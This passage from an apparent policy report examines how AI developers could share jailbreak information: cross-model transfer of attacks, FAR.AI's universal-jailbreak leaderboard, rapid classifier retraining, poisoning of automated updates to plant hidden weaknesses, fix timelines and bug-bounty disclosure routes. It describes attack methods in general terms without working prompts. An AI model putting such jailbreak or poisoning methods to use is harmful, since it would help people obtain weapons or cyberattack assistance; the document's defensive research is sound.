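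The sample of 44 attacks is small, and contestants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the figures. But when the researchers reran the attacks, many failed even on the model they had originally beaten, so some of the apparent failure to transfer is due to unreliable attacks.

Other studies found the same pattern. In *CCJA* (2025), jailbreaks written for better-guarded open models kept working on weaker ones, but those written for weaker models typically lost about 20% of their success on better-guarded ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a single open model also worked at high rates on closed frontier models without changes, and that larger open models were better for developing them. Developers can't repair an open model once people have downloaded it, as FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, so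 attackers can keep practising on it indefinitely.

In an earlier competition for attacks on AI agents, attacks also transferred between models at a high rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) cited this result in warning of "correlated failures", in which the same attack works on many systems. A talk about the competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

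Two studies from 2026 found much less transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, trying to make AI agents send money without permission. Only 83 of the attacks worked on any model, and 43 of those worked on exactly one. The most successful worked on five. On average, an attack that worked on one model worked on about 5% of the other 13. These figures leave out a separate test in which the agent's own instructions told it to comply, where some attacks worked on 13 models. Switching models would probably protect a company from a known attack, but would not make it safer against new ones.

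*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found little transfer even between models from one developer. Attacks developed on one generation of Google's open Gemma models drew harmful answers from that generation 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, but from other generations only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Attacks replayed on other generations avoided a refusal much more often, in about half of attempts on the first generation. An earlier version of the paper reported these higher figures as the transfer rate. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague or useless answer, so counting every non-refusal as a success can make transfer look several times more common than it is. Developers that pool results will need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before they compare them.

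Methods for building attacks may transfer between models better than finished prompts do. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested software that learned by trial and error which kinds of attack to combine against one open model, then attacked a second model without further learning. When it moved from Llama-3 to Mistral, it kept 86% to 98% of its same-model success rate. When it moved from Mistral to Llama-3, it succeeded 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 9% for an existing method. Both models are old and lightly guarded, so these results are only weak evidence about the best-defended models.

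### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

Replay studies start with attacks that have already worked somewhere, so they can exaggerate how exposed a model is to attacks in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran one fixed set of attacks against the leading models of four developers in July.

The FAR.AI team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The team used 360 harmful requests to test the attacks, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests from a domain, then on half of a larger sample. The team counted it as universal if it then succeeded on at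 least 75% of the domain's 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. For cyberattacks alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok cost an average of $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

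The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. The costs for Fable and Sol are minimums. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

The test conditions were nearly identical for the four models. Fable and Sol began at a lower reasoning setting than the other two, but this should have made them easier to jailbreak. The counts are probably too low, because in a sample checked by human reviewers, the automated judge missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts. The judge did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures whether the models complied more than how good their help was.

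Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can work better on strong targets, so a model that passes the test isn't necessarily secure. In August, Gleave, who also worked on the leaderboard, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Newer models from Google and OpenAI both fail sometimes, but still at different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing on any one attempt to get help with chemical weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance. For biological weapons, the figures are 6.2% and 2.9%. The method is too different from FAR.AI's to show whether Google has caught up since July.

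### Would shared defences help more than shared attacks?

A lack of information about attacks is unlikely to explain the results for Grok and Gemini. Most of the techniques involved were already public, and Google has belonged to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement since March 2025. Sixteen months later, combinations of mostly familiar techniques still jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have received useful warnings and used them elsewhere, but the safeguards that protected Fable and Sol would probably have helped Gemini more than another collection of jailbreaks.

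FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is an attempt to spread those defences. It asks developers to stop known or easily discovered versions of the tested jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. FAR.AI says developers can meet it with methods that others have published and already use:

- monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer
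- monitors that look for signs of a harmful answer in the model's internal activity
- separate filters on prompts and outputs, which take the whole conversation into account
- training that keeps users from overriding the developer's instructions

FAR.AI also recommends testing combinations of attacks, since a model that resists each technique alone may fail when someone puts several together.

Two versions of Grok show why a developer needs broad defences. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Its developer may have added a safeguard for biology without fixing the weakness that the attacks exploit.

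If the defences are public, though, developers may need more than a description of them. The strongest safeguards in the test came after more than a year of work on layered defences. A published paper can explain how a classifier works but leave out the training examples, the false positives that annoyed customers and the changes that made no difference. Developers could save one another much work by sharing these privately. Running several layers also takes money and computing power, and more detailed guidance won't help a company that is unwilling to spend them.

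*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher named Davies, supports the view that investment in safeguards matters. Testers broke every system they tried, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers evidently can't rely on greater ability to make a model resistant.

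Shared defences could also make attacks transfer more often. If several companies use the same classifier, a jailbreak that gets past it at one company will get past it at the others. They can reduce this risk by sharing designs and test results while training their own classifiers on partly different examples.

Developers with strong defences have more to gain from learning about new attacks. The competition results suggest that attacks that break well-guarded models are the most likely to work on other models, so Anthropic should try a technique that breaks GPT-5.6 Sol on its own models. It would learn much less from a list of prompts that work on Grok.

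### Do the same people attack several developers' models?

FAR.AI expects that attackers will try other models when one refuses them. This is plausible, but its tests measured models rather than the behaviour of criminals. Reports by the developers' security teams provide some evidence about real attackers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had code for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident they had used an AI model to develop the code, but did not believe the model was Gemini. If the criminals used another company's hosted model, that company could have searched its logs for text from the code and found the account. If they used an open model on their own computers, no company would have had logs to search.

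The same report describes attackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases, packaged as a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude Code. This suggests people Google was tracking were also interested in Claude, though using the plug-in doesn't prove they had Claude accounts. Google also found attackers using intermediary services and automated registration to get anonymous access to AI models and avoid usage limits.

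Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who obtained access in a different way, by stealing the keys that companies use to connect their software to AI models. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such theft may be growing, since the National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports, citing Google, that black-market prices for AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026.

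These cases make simple account records less useful. If an account was stolen from a company, blocking that company everywhere would punish the victim. An intermediary's network address may carry traffic from many people. Another developer would learn more from how the accounts were registered, which tools connected to them and what the attackers did next.

Anthropic also investigated a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, so file hashes would be of little use for identifying the malware. In one operation, the group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July. The two companies had different evidence about related activity, because Anthropic could see the attackers using its models and Microsoft was studying the theft and the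 malware.

Behaviour is harder to record in a shared database than an address. In a separate analysis, Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into the categories of a standard framework, but found that the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous attackers have no identifiers yet. Until someone defines those identifiers, analysts will have to describe the behaviours in words.

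None of these cases shows that one group used models from two named developers, and public reports are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens. Each developer sees only its own accounts and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, rather than typical. A low count could mean either that attackers usually stay with one provider or that nobody has compared the records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google thought the overlap in distillation was worth investigating together, but competitors that copy models may behave differently from criminals.

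Developers could privately compare a sample of confirmed malicious accounts, within the limits of privacy law, to see how many match accounts at other companies. If 5% of developer A's cases match accounts at developer B, a regular exchange might well be worth the effort. If hardly any match, the companies could reserve their effort for the most dangerous actors.

### Which records to send

For jailbreaks, a description of the technique with a few working examples is probably the most useful record for other developers. The examples let recipients check that they have understood the description. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying the prompts because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared wording. An exact prompt alone is still worth testing, especially if it worked on a well-guarded model.

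The most useful addition to a shared jailbreak report might be a note of what stopped the attack. Suppose a jailbreak that worked on developer A's model gets past developer B's refusal training, but B's output classifier catches it. If B reports this, A learns which kind of defence to try. If ten developers tested the same attack and shared which layer stopped it, they would learn about defences as well as attacks. A developer whose model was vulnerable to public techniques could then ask those who had stopped them for classifier designs, training examples and false positive rates.

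Information about attackers is worth sharing when it points to an active, serious threat and describes more than one disposable account. Its value depends on how often attackers move between providers, and there is much less public evidence about that than about whether attacks work across models.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set only to the British and US government institutes. OpenAI and Meta would therefore not have received the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which were the most likely to work on their models too.

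## How quickly must safeguards be updated for sharing to help?

A warning about a jailbreak helps only if the recipient can change its safeguards while attackers are still using the jailbreak. Developers can now retrain a classifier within hours of confirming a new attack, but they may take weeks to notice the attack and days or weeks more to test and release the fix. Sharing mainly shortens the time a company takes to notice an attack.

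### From warning to fix

Suppose developer B receives a record of a jailbreak that worked on developer A's model. B first runs the jailbreak against its own model with every safeguard on, to see whether it works and which safeguard fails. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI follows a similar routine of reproducing each reported jailbreak, putting a defence in place and testing again.

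Because attackers can reword a prompt, B has a language model write hundreds of variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. B also collects harmless prompts in the same style.

B then retrains the classifier on both the new and old examples. In an emergency, B can instead lower the score at which the existing classifier blocks a request. This is quicker but blocks more innocent users.

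Before releasing the new version, B checks that it still catches older attacks and doesn't flag too many harmless requests. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly blocked requests, and even 0.1% means 1,000.

B would usually update its classifier first, because retraining a leading model is so expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks (Piet, Chow and colleagues, *JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025).

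### Learning from one example

The idea of blocking a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release. The researchers doubted that any fixed defence would hold, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update their safeguards in response.

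The researchers tested this on six published jailbreak techniques. Each had a basic form, which the defences could learn from, and a variant withheld from training. For example, if the basic form hid a request in one kind of code, the variant used another. The researchers applied the techniques to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one for training the defences, one for testing them on the basic forms and one for testing on the variants. They also measured how often each defence refused harmless prompts from real ChatGPT users.

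The benchmark compared five defences on three models, including GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it uses known attacks |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the attacks' wording |
| Retrained classifier | The classifier that screens prompts gets further training on the attacks |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings |
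| Examples in context | The classifier reads the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt |
| Added instructions | A language model writes a text to add to every prompt, meant to neutralise the attack |

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6% and of attacks using the unseen variants by 93.6%. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Text patterns also worked well against the basic forms, but their effectiveness dropped much more against the variants.

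Much of the improvement came from generated imitations of the known attacks. For each technique, a language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the known example with a different harmful request. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier without these imitations, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded. With all 1,000 attempts, about 1.3% did. Imitations written by a more capable model also helped the retrained classifier, but made little difference to the other defences.

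These results suggest that developers may need to share only one working prompt for each technique, since the recipient can generate variants itself. However, the researchers fixed the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can probe the updated classifier and keep changing the attack until something works. They also assumed that developers could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is often the hardest part.

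### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes as attackers adopt new prompts. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted and voted on them.

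The website supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so the researchers simulated which ones attackers would have used each day. They drew ten a day, producing 3,000 examples. Each draw had an even chance of favouring the most popular jailbreaks, as a novice might, or those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Another 900 examples came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, after much relabelling by hand. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one. The dataset is therefore a plausible reconstruction of how jailbreaks spread, but it doesn't record the attacks any one company faced.

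Researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks in the first month of data and tested it on the following nine months. Without any updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, it missed 4.2% on average over the whole period. A detector retrained every week on correctly labelled prompts missed only 0.3%.

Labelling every prompt by hand would cost far too much, so the researchers also tried self-training. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. It again missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks. In the final month of data, monthly self-training worked as well as weekly.

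Self-training worked much less well when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The researchers used this harder test to compare retraining intervals:

| Retraining interval | Missed with correct labels, 0.3% false positives | Missed with own labels, 0.3% false positives | Missed with correct labels, 1% false positives | Missed with own labels, 1% false positives |
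|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two months | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| One month | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| One week | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Correct labels made much more difference than frequent retraining. When retrained on correct labels, the detector did nearly as well with updates every two months as with weekly updates. When retrained on its own labels, at a false positive rate of 1%, it did worse than with no retraining, presumably because it was learning from its mistakes.

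This is a good argument for sharing, because a jailbreak that another developer has already confirmed is, in effect, a correct label that the recipient didn't have to produce. The results also suggest that weekly updates are unnecessary for familiar kinds of jailbreak, at least if those jailbreaks still change as slowly as they did in 2023. The simulated attackers mostly reused popular prompts and didn't try to adapt to the detector, so attacks on today's leading models may change faster.

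Sudden changes are harder to handle. When the researchers tried two families of machine-generated attacks that were absent from the training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A slower monitor they had also built caught 51% and 79%. It separates the suspected trick from the harmful request, then tries the trick with ten other harmful requests. Developers could use such a monitor to find new techniques for their staff to examine, or they could learn of a new technique from a company that had already found it.

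### Updating classifiers in production

Anthropic adopted variant generation for its own safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier classifier. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier half. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. This is more realistic evidence than a benchmark with fixed variants, because the later prompts came from people who were still looking for new attacks.

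Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. It also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology examples would probably reduce the error rate.

The Chinese security company Sangfor has automated most of the process of updating a classifier that it sells to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes five hours to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, three to check and select them, and six to train the classifier. Two of the six updates in the study needed another eight hours of training. Each update therefore took 16 to 24 hours, compared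 with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

The software releases a new version only if that version does well on the new threat and is not much worse on any old one. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, whereas staff had previously managed three or four a month. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that wrote the training examples were also weak in that language.

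Some updates also reduced false positives. Before the classifier was trained on jailbreaks that use role-play, it flagged 67% of harmless prompts in the test set for that technique, compared with 1.7% afterwards. The training examples included harmless role-play as well as attacks, so the classifier learned to tell them apart.

Sangfor was evaluating its own product. The 16 to 24 hours start when staff begin looking into a threat, so they exclude the time the attack went unnoticed. Because the system handles only single exchanges, it would not help much with an attack that develops over a long conversation.

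More training examples can't fix every weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited the separate checks on prompts and answers in Anthropic's earlier system, so the company moved to a classifier that reads both together. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as before. Anthropic later ran the production version on live traffic for a month to measure how many requests it would flag. A month is reasonable for testing a new design but far too long for an urgent fix.

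### Corrupting the update

Automatic updates give attackers another target. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who submits doctored jailbreaks can corrupt the variants that a language model writes from them, and therefore the classifier trained on those variants. About 18 doctored submissions were enough to affect 1% of a 6,000-example training set.

In one set of experiments, the retrained classifier blocked harmless requests of a kind the attacker had chosen. It flagged up to 100% of questions in a certain format, and 95% of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT. A competitor could use this to make a rival's product less useful for a particular profession or subject. In other experiments, the attacker created a hidden weakness that made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful prompts. The researchers used publicly available classifiers and their own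 copy of the update process, so the rates may be lower on a commercial service with other checks.

A shared pool could spread such a submission to several companies at once. Testing whether each jailbreak works on arrival would not be enough, because the doctored ones work too. Sangfor's software checks whether every generated example is really harmful, which would probably catch many of the harmless prompts mislabelled as attacks. Ming and colleagues also keep a person at the start of each update, partly to make the system harder to poison. The few hours these checks take are a minor drawback compared with retraining several companies' classifiers on bad data.

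### How long fixes have taken

Developers seldom publish both when they learned of a jailbreak and when they fixed it. The best available figures cover jailbreaks, ordinary software flaws and developers' plans. Among the cases covered are a flaw in ChatGPT's agent that the security company Aurascape reported on 4 August 2025, and an attack on the same product that government testers at CAISI reported to OpenAI.

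| Case | What needed changing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT's agent | Software flaws and defences against hijacking the agent | One business day |
| Aurascape's report to OpenAI | A software flaw | Up to two weeks |
| Anthropic's 2025 plan for ordinary jailbreaks | Adjustments to a classifier | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's 2025 plan for fundamental weaknesses | New defences or a new design | Weeks to months |
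| Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | A new classifier | 19 days from the government's order to the model's return |
| Fable 5's unnecessary biology refusals | A classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests | Several weeks |

The one-day fix shows that a large developer can act quickly, but engineers can often repair a software flaw without changing how a classifier treats millions of other requests. The Fable 5 figure probably overstates the time the technical work required, because Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before it could restore the model.

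A developer can block broadly first and refine its safeguards later, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining the classifier and checking the result. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. A company that receives an alarming jailbreak report could use the same approach, but its legitimate users might have to put up with the emergency measure for weeks.

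When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't published how quickly it has acted on later reports.

A quick fix may not last, either. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

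Software can also help attackers find a working jailbreak again after a fix. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. A developer should therefore keep testing variants of a jailbreak after releasing an update, and tell other developers if one works.

Developers can also find attacks without waiting for a warning. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and said it would keep searching while the model was in use. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar approach to attacks hidden in web pages. These searches make a company less dependent on others, but the British institute's results suggest that even a very large search misses some attacks.

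### What each day of delay costs

A simple calculation shows how much harm a warning might prevent:

harmful completions = attempts per day × success rate × days of exposure

days of exposure = detection delay + sharing delay + update delay

In a hypothetical example, attackers begin using a new jailbreak against developers A and B on the same day. They make 40 attempts a day on B's model and succeed 25% of the time, so they get ten harmful completions (answers that give them the forbidden help) a day. A notices the attack after four days and could warn B a day later. Without a warning, B would take 30 days to notice it.

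| Situation at B | Detection | Sharing | Update | Exposure | Harmful completions | Harmful completions if attackers stop after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, fast update | 30 days | None | 5 days | 35 days | 350 | 210 |
| Warning, fast update | 4 days | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 100 | 100 |
| No warning, slow update | 30 days | None | 30 days | 60 days | 600 | 210 |
| Warning, slow update | 4 days | 1 day | 30 days | 35 days | 350 | 210 |

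If B can update in five days, A's warning saves 25 days and prevents 250 harmful completions. If B takes 30 days, the warning still saves 25 days against attackers who persist, but B is no better off than if it had received no warning and updated in five days. If B takes 30 days and the attackers stop after three weeks, the warning prevents nothing, because B's fix arrives two weeks after the attacks end.

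The attackers' own schedule therefore sets the deadline. If they use the jailbreak for L days, then:

days saved = the smaller of L and B's exposure without a warning − the smaller of L and B's exposure with one

When L is 21 days, B saves 21 − 10 = 11 days with a fast update and 21 − 21 = 0 days with a slow one. A slow sender can also eliminate the benefit. If A spends 26 days checking its record before sharing it, B's exposure returns to 35 days even with a fast update.

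The calculation also assumes the update stops the attack completely. Suppose attackers switch to a variant, and the update reduces their success rate by 93.6%, as in Peng and colleagues' test on unseen variants. The rate falls from 25% to 1.6%. At 40 attempts a day, B would still produce about 19 harmful completions a month until it fixed the variant too.

Counting completions works best for crimes such as fraud, where each answer does limited harm. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need fewer answers over a longer period. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, closing a jailbreak within ten days could interrupt the project, even if the attacker already had some useful answers. But if a single answer could cause great harm, the damage might be done before anyone noticed the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that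 quick updates alone may be inadequate in such cases.

Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company fixes them. If each one works for two days before it is fixed, one could appear every ten days without exceeding one day in five, but if each works for ten days, one could appear only every 50 days. Shared warnings could help Anthropic stay within its estimate by speeding up fixes, but only for jailbreaks that another company noticed first.

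### Open models and old versions

A warning can't stop attackers from misusing an open model they have already downloaded, because they can keep using the old version and leave out any separate classifier. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise run it without the company's safeguards.

A company that hosts an open model for customers is better able to respond, because it can put its own classifier in front of the model and update the classifier when it receives a warning. This protects the hosted service, but an attacker with enough computing power can run the same model elsewhere.

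Companies that build products on a developer's hosted model may get an improved classifier automatically. Those that run their own copy of a classifier have to install each new version, and an old version can be weak against new attacks. Ming and colleagues compared versions using F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many attacks a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Against jailbreaks that disguise requests in mathematical notation, Sangfor's original classifier scored 58. It scored 69 after five updates for other threats, and 97 after an update for these jailbreaks. The best of eight freely available classifiers scored 78.

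An update may also not apply to customers with special access. Anthropic lets some vetted organisations use its models without the classifiers that block answers in real time. Criminals have stolen companies' access keys before, and if they stole one from such an organisation, a better classifier would not stop them. The developer would have to find the stolen key and cancel it.

A deployer that can't retrain its own classifier would gain little from receiving the jailbreak itself. It needs to know which version of its supplier's safeguards blocks the jailbreak, when that version will reach its service and what it can restrict in the meantime.

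## How do outside researchers' findings reach every affected developer?

Many of the jailbreaks that developers fix come from people who don't work for them. A government institute or a large company can usually get a developer's attention. An independent researcher has to choose among bug bounties, email addresses, feedback buttons and social media, and each private channel reaches only one company.

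Suppose a researcher working alone finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All four companies need to know about it, and nobody else should see the prompt.

### Four routes for one finding

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty when it launched the programme in March, but it runs private bounties for certain harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal one to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the previous version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

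Anthropic has a similar bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It pays up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated critique. Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the NDAs in August and report that Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the non-profit MATS and has found universal jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

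OpenAI's NDA becomes a problem when the researcher wants to warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that neither company's terms clearly allow a report to a second developer. The researcher could run the same technique on Gemini and treat the result as a new finding, but the technique itself is probably among the "findings" that the NDA covers.

If a researcher reports a jailbreak to OpenAI, the company could pass it to Google and Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI isn't a member, so it would not receive the report. The researcher might never learn whether OpenAI had told anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found little evidence that developers share outside reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. But private sharing leaves little public evidence, so the paper could have missed some cases.

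A researcher who doesn't want to sign an NDA can try emailing the developer. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules for ordinary security flaws exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a weapons jailbreak to developers. That is too strong in Anthropic's case, but having an address doesn't guarantee that the right team will read the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of technical flaws within three business days but doesn't promise this for jailbreaks.

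SpaceXAI also directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to know whether he needed to contact someone else.

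Google asks users to report harmful answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels, such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and the button produced no acknowledgement.

That leaves social media, where many people already post their jailbreaks. A public post could reach all four developers within hours, but it would reach attackers at the same time.

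The researcher would have found it easier to report a jailbreak for hacking. After the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

| Route | Who can use it | Highest reward | Can the researcher tell another developer? |
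|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Unclear under the NDA |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Unclear under the NDA |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes |
| Anthropic's email addresses | Anyone | None stated | No NDA to sign |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Anyone | None stated | No NDA to sign |
| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | None | No NDA to sign |

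The researcher therefore earns the most under the strictest terms. Jailbreaks also pay less than the most serious security flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for those flaws to nearly $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

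### Why developers want secrecy

Anthropic says it wants to coordinate the timing of disclosures to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. This is a good reason to delay publication until a fix is ready, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should stay silent about a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed, or why they shouldn't tell other developers about a jailbreak. In its policy for technical flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to send separate reports to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports.

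OpenAI didn't explain the NDA when it announced its biology bounty, but one likely reason is to keep the test questions secret. To win the full reward in the GPT-5.5 round, a researcher had to get answers to five fixed biology questions with a single prompt. Publishing those questions would show attackers what OpenAI considers most dangerous, and OpenAI would have to write new ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed, and would exempt reports to governments and other affected developers from confidentiality. The exemption for other developers seems easy to grant. Google already handles dangerous biological information when it tests its own models, so telling Google adds little risk, and OpenAI would mainly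 lose the chance to keep an embarrassing result from a competitor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers grade the jailbreaks that researchers report, usually by criteria the researchers can't see, and have a reason to grade them low. The two want companies to publish those criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so.

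They attribute Anthropic's more open cyber programme to the company's need to show the government it had a credible process, which fits the timing. Anthropic may also consider weapons jailbreaks too dangerous to discuss as freely. That would justify stricter rules on publication, but not on warning another developer.

Google has given two reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write that in-product reports capture details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out long-term safety training across the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content, because such a programme's main purpose is to find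 security flaws and abuse.

Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box, which makes a flaw harder to reproduce. Google could use a dedicated form that asks for the version and context and lets the researcher describe the technique.

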